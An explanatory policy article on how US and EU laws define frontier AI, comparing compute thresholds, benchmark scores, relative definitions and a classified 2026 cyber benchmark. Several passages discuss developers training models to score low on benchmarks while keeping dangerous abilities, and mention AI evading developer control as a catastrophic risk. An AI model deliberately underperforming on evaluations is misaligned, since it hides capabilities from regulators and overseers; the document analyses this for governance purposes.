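# Defining frontier AI by benchmark scores: algorithmic progress, hidden capabilities and the alternatives

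## What a legal definition of frontier AI has to do, and where the laws now draw the line

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that place special duties on the companies building these models. Legislators worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human direction, or escape its developer's control.

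Each of these laws needs a rule for deciding which models it covers, and the phrase "most capable" does not provide one. The laws enacted so far rely mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. Another option is the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks or questions that researchers use to compare models. Critics object that progress in training methods soon makes any fixed score obsolete, and that a developer could train a model to score low while it keeps the dangerous ability. How serious these objections are depends partly on the alternatives, which also have flaws, and partly on what the definition is for.

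### What makes a test good

A company cannot comply with a rule, and an official cannot enforce it, unless both can tell whether a given model falls under it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a survey of drafting choices in US and EU law, describes the problems that a vague definition causes. Some developers do more than the law requires out of caution, while others unintentionally do less and face punishment. The public pays for litigation over the rule's scope and gets less protection.

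*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offered an early definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The definition uses "could" because many of the safeguards the paper proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, even harmful ones. For example, researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules. The paper would leave a tool like that to more targeted rules.

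They also admitted that their wording was too imprecise for binding law, and in an appendix they listed the requirements for a legal definition. Drawing on legal scholarship, they wrote that it should cover neither too much nor too little, be precise, be understandable to people without expert knowledge, take little effort to apply, and accommodate technical progress. They added that a developer should be able to tell before training a model whether the rules will apply.

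California's legislature wrote a similar list into SB 53, its frontier AI law of September 2025. According to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a developer can determine its own status before training or deployment, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

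A good test tracks danger, works before harm occurs, gives the same answer whoever applies it, resists manipulation and stays valid as the technology changes. Anderljung and colleagues found none of the approaches they considered fully satisfying, partly because some of these qualities conflict. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts but not what the finished model will be able to do, and in 2023 there was no rigorous method for predicting this. A test that applies early therefore has to rely on inputs such as computing power, while tracking danger closely requires testing the finished model. *Legal Considerations* raises the separate problem of manipulation, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it.

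### From compute to capability to risk

To train a model, computers adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second without a pause, would need almost four months to perform that many.

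A benchmark score measures how well a finished model performs. A typical benchmark has hundreds or thousands of problems, such as exam questions or programming tasks, with known answers, and the score is the share that the model gets right.

Legislators ultimately care about the harm a model could cause. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or by evading control. But whether SB 53 covers a model depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

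*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the chain of proxies that connects the compute count to harm. Compute is a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have tended to be able to do more. Scaling laws describe this pattern by relating a model's error on its training task to its size and the compute and data used to train it. They are much less useful for predicting particular abilities because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, that error doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks, and some abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow.

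Capability is in turn used as a proxy for risk, but the two are also only loosely related. The danger from a model that could help someone make a toxin depends on how many malicious people would use it, how competent they are, whether they can access it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a "very imperfect" one. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions that use one proxy to stand in for another easily stop serving their original purpose.

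A high score on biology questions is evidence that a model could help with a pathogen, but using a benchmark does not shorten the step from that ability to actual harm. A benchmark does measure what training produced, rather than forecasting it from what went in. That is a real advantage if the measurement is honest and current, which the two objections dispute.

Loose proxies cause both under-inclusion, which leaves out models a rule was meant to cover, and over-inclusion, which brings in models it was not. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A company with better methods could use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that breaks into computer networks as well as any model above the threshold, and the law would not cover it. A second company could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a badly planned training run, end up with a mediocre chatbot, and have the same legal duties as the leading developers.

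The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax, because developers face audits and reports for models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition to be over-inclusive because a model's abilities are so hard to predict, so they wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. California's legislature knowingly accepted some under-inclusion. In its findings, it stated its aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for further legislation.

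### A trigger for scrutiny or a standard for release

Regulators in older industries often set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, to take an example from Koessler and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of an AI model with anything like that reliability. Koessler and colleagues therefore give each kind of threshold a different job:

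- Compute thresholds work as an initial filter. They pick out models that warrant further scrutiny, oversight and some precautions, such as better security.
- Capability thresholds are the main trigger for extra safety measures, which the developer must have in place before it goes ahead with a risky step such as a release.
- Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for such decisions. For now they should inform the choice of capability thresholds without dictating it.

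On this view, a compute figure should determine only whether a model must be examined more closely, never whether a company may release it.

Which errors are acceptable in a definition depends on whether it serves as a filter or a release standard. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, the law may require no further examination that could correct the mistake. That is a reason to make a filter too broad rather than too narrow. A release standard that is too broad keeps useful products off the market, so it needs to match actual danger much more closely.

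The effect of concealment also depends on how the law uses the score. Suppose a developer has trained a model to do badly on a named benchmark. If the score is used to filter which models the law covers, the low score exempts the model. If the score is one part of an assessment that the law already requires, the assessors have other evidence to compare it with, perhaps including access to the model and its training records.

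SB 53 follows the two-stage pattern, using compute to determine which developers it covers and then relying on capability thresholds that the developers choose themselves. A developer whose model crosses 10^26 operations may still release it, but must publish a transparency report by the day of deployment and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the protections they apply in response. In the EU, according to Koessler and colleagues, developers whose models cross the compute threshold must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

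### Four kinds of definition

Proposals for the coverage test fall into four groups.

- A fixed-score definition covers any model that scores above a stated number on a named benchmark.
- A relative definition covers models within a stated distance of the best current models, however good those are.
- An effort-based definition goes by what went into a model or a company: training compute, its cost, or spending on research.
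- A judged-capability definition describes an ability in words, such as making it substantially easier for a non-expert to build a chemical weapon, and leaves a regulator to decide whether a model has it.

Drafters can combine these tests. Joining two with "or" covers every model that meets either, which guards against under-inclusion, while joining them with "and" covers only models that meet both. As *Legal Considerations* explains, the final text of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost.

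### The lines in December 2026

The 10^26 compute threshold entered US policy as a placeholder in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. According to *Legal Considerations*, the order directed the Department of Commerce to write a fuller set of technical conditions and applied the threshold until the department had done so. The Center for Data Innovation says that no model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time, and it sees no strong technical basis for the number. Three states have since adopted the threshold, and two federal proposals use it.

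| Text | Status | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
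| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Coverage depends on AI research and development spending |

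The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat California's definitions almost word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the compute figure for the Illinois law as enacted. All three laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the compute threshold by splitting its training into stages. They also include affiliates' revenue, so a small subsidiary of a very large company is not treated as small.

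New York adopted this wording in an amendment to the act its governor signed in December 2025. She negotiated the amendment with lawmakers, who introduced it in January 2026 and passed it in March, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The original act had a $100 million floor on the cost of compute and also covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the outputs of a stronger model. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the amendment replaced both provisions with California's language. A distilled model now falls under New York's law only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

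Two hypothetical cases show how the thresholds differ. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU presumption but under none of the American texts. A startup with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer in California. It must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but it does not have to write a safety framework. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for the incident report. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year.

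In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Its model definition matches the one in the state laws, according to a comparison by the Center for Data Innovation. The draft defines "large frontier developers" as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists several differences from the state laws, including a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers" as well as large ones, a different definition of "critical safety incident" and federal penalties of up to $1 million per day.

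In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. The bill keeps the draft's 10^26 threshold for models (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Its test for companies differs from the draft's, and Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, described the bill as tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

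None of these American texts uses a benchmark score to define a frontier model. The EU AI Act doesn't set a score either, but it names benchmarks among the tools for judging whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

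## The case for benchmark scores, and the texts that have used them

American policy has nevertheless made some use of benchmarks. In 2023 an advocacy group in Washington proposed using a test score to trigger federal licensing. The California Senate passed a bill with a benchmark clause in May 2024, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. These texts use benchmarks very differently, but they all rest on the same argument.

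### Measuring the finished model

Legislators want to know what a model can do, and testing it is the most direct way to find out. A compute threshold assumes that a given amount of computation produces a certain level of ability, but that level changes as methods improve. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a definition based on capabilities avoids this problem, so it is more likely to stay accurate as training becomes more efficient.

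A benchmark score would correct both errors in the earlier example of two companies. On a good hacking benchmark, the cheaply trained model that breaks into networks would score high, so the law would cover it. The expensive but mediocre chatbot would score low, and its developer would be spared the cost of audits and reports.

Regulators can also choose a test that fits the danger they are worried about. A compute count is the same whether a model has learned to write poetry or to exploit flaws in software. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the 2026 order on these grounds. It argues that a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the one in President Biden's 2023 order.

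Supporters can add that outsiders can check a benchmark score, whereas they usually have to estimate training compute because the developer holds the records. Anyone with access to a model can ask it a public benchmark's questions and count the right answers. If a company reports 60% and a university laboratory gets 75%, the regulator has a reason to investigate. This check requires public questions and access to the model, which outsiders usually get only after the company releases it.

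Supporters of this approach have to accept two drawbacks. *Legal Considerations* says that accurate benchmarks for the abilities of general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to create. Scores also come too late for a rule that applies before a training run starts, although developers can get some earlier warning by testing partly trained versions of a model.

### A fixed score: 70% on MMLU

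The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that launched in 2023 to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, proposed a fixed-score definition that year. Its proposed law would have created a federal authority to monitor AI hardware and license the development of frontier models. A model would have counted as frontier AI if it met any one of several conditions, including a score of 70% on the MMLU benchmark. Other conditions concerned the cost of training, the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of training data. The first version set the data threshold at one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

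MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and history. The questions range from school to professional level. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25%. The exam tests broad knowledge and some reasoning, but not whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or guide someone through making a weapon.

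The group chose 70% because Meta's Llama 2, then the best model that anyone could download, scored 68.9%. The group saw little point in regulating weaker models, since anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead. It thought people could plausibly develop a stronger model into something dangerous. It also worried that if governments ever halted AI progress, developers would carry on by improving the best model they could download.

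Critics replied that dozens of models had already passed the 70% threshold. The gap between 68.9% and 70% is about 150 of the exam's 14,000 test questions. Developers had closed it by fine-tuning Llama 2 (training the finished model further on new data). The critics considered these models laughably far from dangerous. They put 70% at about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and one of them expected Llama models to pass 80% within six months.

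They also noted that GPT-4 had just reached 89% with carefully written prompts and an adjustment for errors in the exam. The same model gets different scores with different prompts and answer keys, so a law that names a score also has to specify how to run and grade the test.

The dispute was partly about who would have to apply for a license. The group had claimed its proposals would not affect the vast majority of AI developers, but after the criticism it said instead that the rules would cover only a few laboratories and the people working with their models. Critics answered that those people numbered in the thousands, and that the most popular version of Llama 2 alone had more than 500,000 downloads. One critic predicted that an agency facing thousands of applications would become a nuisance to harmless projects or approve everything without review. The trillion-token condition drew particular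 criticism because it covered every version of Llama 2, and the group revised it.

In its defense, the group explained that it had deliberately set the 70% line well before the point where models become dangerous. It said that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. The law needed a concrete definition, and the group wanted one broad enough to give the licensing authority legal power over any model that might be catastrophic.

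This is a reasonable defense of a filter, where missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a safe one. But the proposal would have required a license, and applying for one unnecessarily costs a small developer far more than filing an unnecessary report.

The group's reason for choosing 70% is also a reason not to write any fixed number into a statute. If the line belongs just above the best downloadable model, it has to move whenever someone releases a better one. The group accepted that it might need to raise the figure before Congress could pass the bill, and it wanted an expert-led agency to keep adapting the criteria afterwards. One critic suggested a relative definition instead, set at a percentage of the leading models' performance.

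The episode does support the claim that outsiders can check which models meet a benchmark threshold. MMLU was public, and so were the scores of many downloadable models, so critics could show which models the definition would cover while it was still a proposal.

### A benchmark as a backstop: SB 1047

California's SB 1047 used benchmarks to supplement a compute threshold. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a 2024 model above that line. Developers were to judge performance with the benchmarks commonly used to measure the general ability of leading models.

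According to *Legal Considerations*, the benchmark clause was meant to "future-proof" the bill against algorithmic progress. Suppose that by 2028 a company needs only 10^25 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The compute threshold would miss the new model, but the benchmark clause would cover it.

Unlike the 2023 proposal, the bill named neither a benchmark nor a score, so developers could switch to new tests when leading models got nearly everything right on the old ones. But developers would have had to work out for themselves which benchmarks were in common use and how close a result had to be to count as similar. They also had no large enough model to compare with. *Legal Considerations* puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a developer would have had to estimate how well a larger 2024 model would have performed.

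The words "could reasonably be expected" let a developer apply the clause before training, which dealt with the timing problem. But they also replaced a measurement with a forecast, so the clause lost some of the directness that makes benchmarks attractive.

A model was covered if it met either test, so a low benchmark score could not exempt one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Making a model do badly on benchmarks could help a developer avoid coverage only if the model was below that compute threshold.

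Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the benchmark clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A newly trained model was now covered only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, whereas before it could qualify on either compute or benchmark performance. The hypothetical models below show the effect.

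| Newly trained model | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, cost $150 million | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, cost $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, cost $20 million, performs like a 2024 model above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, cost $20 million, performs much worse than that | Not covered | Not covered |

The cost condition would have made no difference at first, because a training run above 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million. It would have mattered more as computation became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new statute.

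Each version had a weakness. The benchmark clause compared every future model with the technology of 2024, so it would have covered more and more cheap, ordinary models as methods improved. The final text would have exempted any cheap model, however capable.

The EU AI Act gives benchmarks a less decisive role. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it considers seven criteria, including benchmark results, the model's size and its number of users. The Commission can also add benchmarks as the technology changes.

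### A classified benchmark: the order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" by a benchmark alone. A model is covered if its ability in cyber operations reaches a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmarking process. The full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute, cost or revenue figure.

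The order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model the company withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The White House had a nearly identical order ready in late May but abruptly postponed it, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The period for government access to a model fell from 90 days to 30, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

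The Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for the benchmark. The Treasury takes part directly, Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The departments had 60 days, until August 1, to develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department's standards institute.

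The order leaves the content of the tests, the scoring method and the threshold to these agencies. It also says that the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether each model is covered. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take this to mean that the director decides which models are covered. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the director's role in the same way. If they are right, the director decides whether a model's score leads to designation and may have some room for judgment.

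The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers by August 1. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the two choose together. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

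This part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license or any other required approval for a new model, and the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. Coverage can bring a model new users as well as scrutiny, because another part of the order directs Homeland Security to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

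Handing over a model is voluntary, but the government can designate a model even if its developer declines to take part. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objecting that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest".

If a developer refuses to take part, officials can still test its model like any other customer once it is on sale, but they cannot examine it before release. The order therefore depends on developers' cooperation for the early warning it is supposed to provide.

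The benchmark is also too narrow. Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Theo Bearman, who wants the designation to take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and of the ability to speed up AI research. A model that was exceptionally helpful to someone making a pathogen but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. When a test is chosen to fit a particular danger, each additional danger needs its own test.

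O'Brien worries about models that companies never intend to release. Companies often use their most capable models internally long before the public sees them, and the order counts its 30 days back from a planned release. The America First Policy Institute proposes using the classified benchmark to cover such models. Developers would have to disclose any system that scores at or above their state-of-the-art level, whatever its stage of development.

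### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the administration went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and only companies taking part in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

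The public knows about the framework's contents from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they describe a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

If these accounts are accurate, the definition used in practice differs from the one in the order. "State-of-the-art" suggests a comparison with other models, and "national security risks" requires a judgment. The classified score may supply the detail both terms lack, but nobody outside the process can tell whether it does.

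The word "closed-source" matters most, because it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nolan notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the excluded models include releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that come close to the best American models. Benchmarks are attractive mainly because they identify a capable model however its developer made it, but under this definition an open-weight model could get the highest score on the hacking test and still not be covered.

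Nolan also describes the reported procedure, in which developers should submit models that are as close as possible to ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail. Axios reported that the framework would also limit employees' access to the models, which may mean that a company could not freely use its own model during the review.

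Government reviews had begun before the framework existed. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start this way. The wider release came on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

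Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror these evaluations. There is much less evidence about what has happened since August. At the end of that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to all models and was talking to many companies. Kosiba did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased model, and Defense One concluded that the remarks did not show that the program was fully operational. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

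The earlier reviews raise doubts about how voluntary the program is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer. The government imposed those controls under a separate legal power, before the benchmark was due, so they don't show what a designation leads to. But they give companies a reason to cooperate that the order's text does not. If a designation delays a release in practice, the threshold works more like a release standard than a filter, and setting it in the wrong place does more damage.

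### What secrecy gains and what it costs

A developer can download MMLU, train a model on the questions and raise its score without making the model more capable. A developer that wants to avoid regulation can use the same questions to train the model to fail. Keeping the questions secret makes both much harder. It also keeps them out of the public text that developers collect as training data, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers by accident. A hacking test may also need secrecy because realistic tasks could show attackers useful methods or reveal which abilities the government fears most.

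Secrecy does not remove the problem, because every developer knows from the order that the benchmark measures cyber capabilities and could try to suppress hacking ability in general without knowing any of the tasks. Developers could also learn roughly where the threshold lies by asking about successive versions of a model, since the framework lets them ask about models in development. The reported preference for models nearly ready for launch would give them fewer chances to do this, but officials would also see each model later.

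A secret threshold makes planning difficult for an honest developer because, unlike with a compute threshold, the company has never seen the cutoff and can't run the test. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advice to clients of the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest that developers assess their models' cyber capabilities themselves, obtain security clearances for staff and allow for a possible 30-day delay in their release schedules. Large companies can do this more easily than small ones, and they have also seen more of the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules.

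The public can no longer check the threshold. With MMLU, critics could look up which models scored above 70% and argue that the figure was too low. Nobody outside the process can do this with the classified benchmark, so a threshold that is far too high or too low could stay in place unnoticed. Models could also become too capable for the test to measure. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that this was already happening to the available ways of measuring hacking ability. If it happened to the classified benchmark, only the agencies and the developers they chose to inform would know.

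Outsiders also can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government will not release the reasoning behind its evaluations. The two organizations have very different views on regulation, but they agree that the public can't assess withheld results.

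Another source of public evidence shrank at about the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, tests advanced models and had been publishing reports on them. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Reports of this instruction prompted the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Outsiders could have compared CAISI's evaluations with the NSA's decisions.

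Much of this secrecy does not protect the test. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reports that the threshold is also classified, but the order does not classify the framework. Publishing the definition of a covered model, the names of the agencies that decide and the rules for trusted partners would not help anyone prepare for a hacking test. A White House official was not making a security argument in telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

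Five Democratic senators asked for a division along these lines in a letter of August 3, described in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked how the government would classify models as national security risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it.

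Even if the framework were published, the public could not verify individual scores, because the questions have to stay secret for the test to keep its value. Bearman suggests giving qualified third parties enough access to models to evaluate them rigorously, mainly because government testers may not keep up with the number of new models. Evaluators with security clearances could also check the classified benchmark by rerunning it on a sample of models and publishing only how often their results agreed with the NSA's.

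## The case for measuring effort: compute, cost and research spending

A rule based on training compute needs no test questions, so officials have none to keep secret. It also doesn't matter whether the model would perform at its full ability on a test, because nobody has to test it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this approach while accepting that tests of a model's abilities track risk more closely than compute does. They argue that a filter has to rely on something people can measure easily and early, and that compute is currently the most suitable measure.

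### Known before training, checkable afterwards

A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan it in detail. Before training starts, they can estimate the compute it will use from the model's design and the amount of training data. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as strong security against theft of the model. A benchmark score comes too late for this, since a thief could copy the model before anyone had tested it.

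Compute is also hard to manipulate. With a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker model, so a developer that stays below the threshold gives up capability. Heim and Koessler contrast this with a benchmark score, which a developer might be able to lower without much effect on what the model can do. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler treat this as natural progress rather than evasion. Either way, a regulator could miss dangerous models that fall below the threshold, though gradual progress gives some warning.

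Measuring effort also avoids discouraging companies from studying their own models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that if dangerous properties triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. That would be especially harmful because the public relies on these companies for much of what it knows about the risks. A compute total stays the same however much testing the developer does. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize compute thresholds, but this part of their argument supports measuring inputs.

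Outsiders can also check the total computation. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. This check is weaker when a developer owns its data centers, because no outside company keeps the records. Even a cloud company may not know how much of a customer's computation went into a particular model.

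Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, even though some of them may be harmless. Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties.

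### Counting the operations

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token of text, engineers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

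Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token would need about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below both thresholds despite having more than twice as many parameters as the dense model.

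Another method calculates total compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 20,000 of these chips would finish the 400-billion-parameter model in about nine and a half weeks. In practice, chips are idle much of the time while data is moved. If they averaged 40% of their top speed, the run would take almost 24 weeks. An auditor working from chip-hours therefore also needs to know how efficiently the chips ran. If the two methods give very different totals, something in the developer's figures is wrong.

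No standard method exists for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler recommend guidance from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Issue Brief* treats compute as a stopgap until people can base thresholds more directly on capabilities. They also think the exact method matters little, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% error equals about seven weeks of growth. An error that size is small for a regulator deciding roughly where to put a threshold, but it could be important for a company whose model comes out at 9 × 10^25 operations, because it could move the model across a 10^26 threshold.

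### What the count has to include

The formula covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Heim and Koessler would exclude this later training from the count. They argue that the scaling laws that justify compute thresholds describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. Recounting compute for every version would also bring many more companies under the rules, because companies other than the original developer repeatedly fine-tune the same model.

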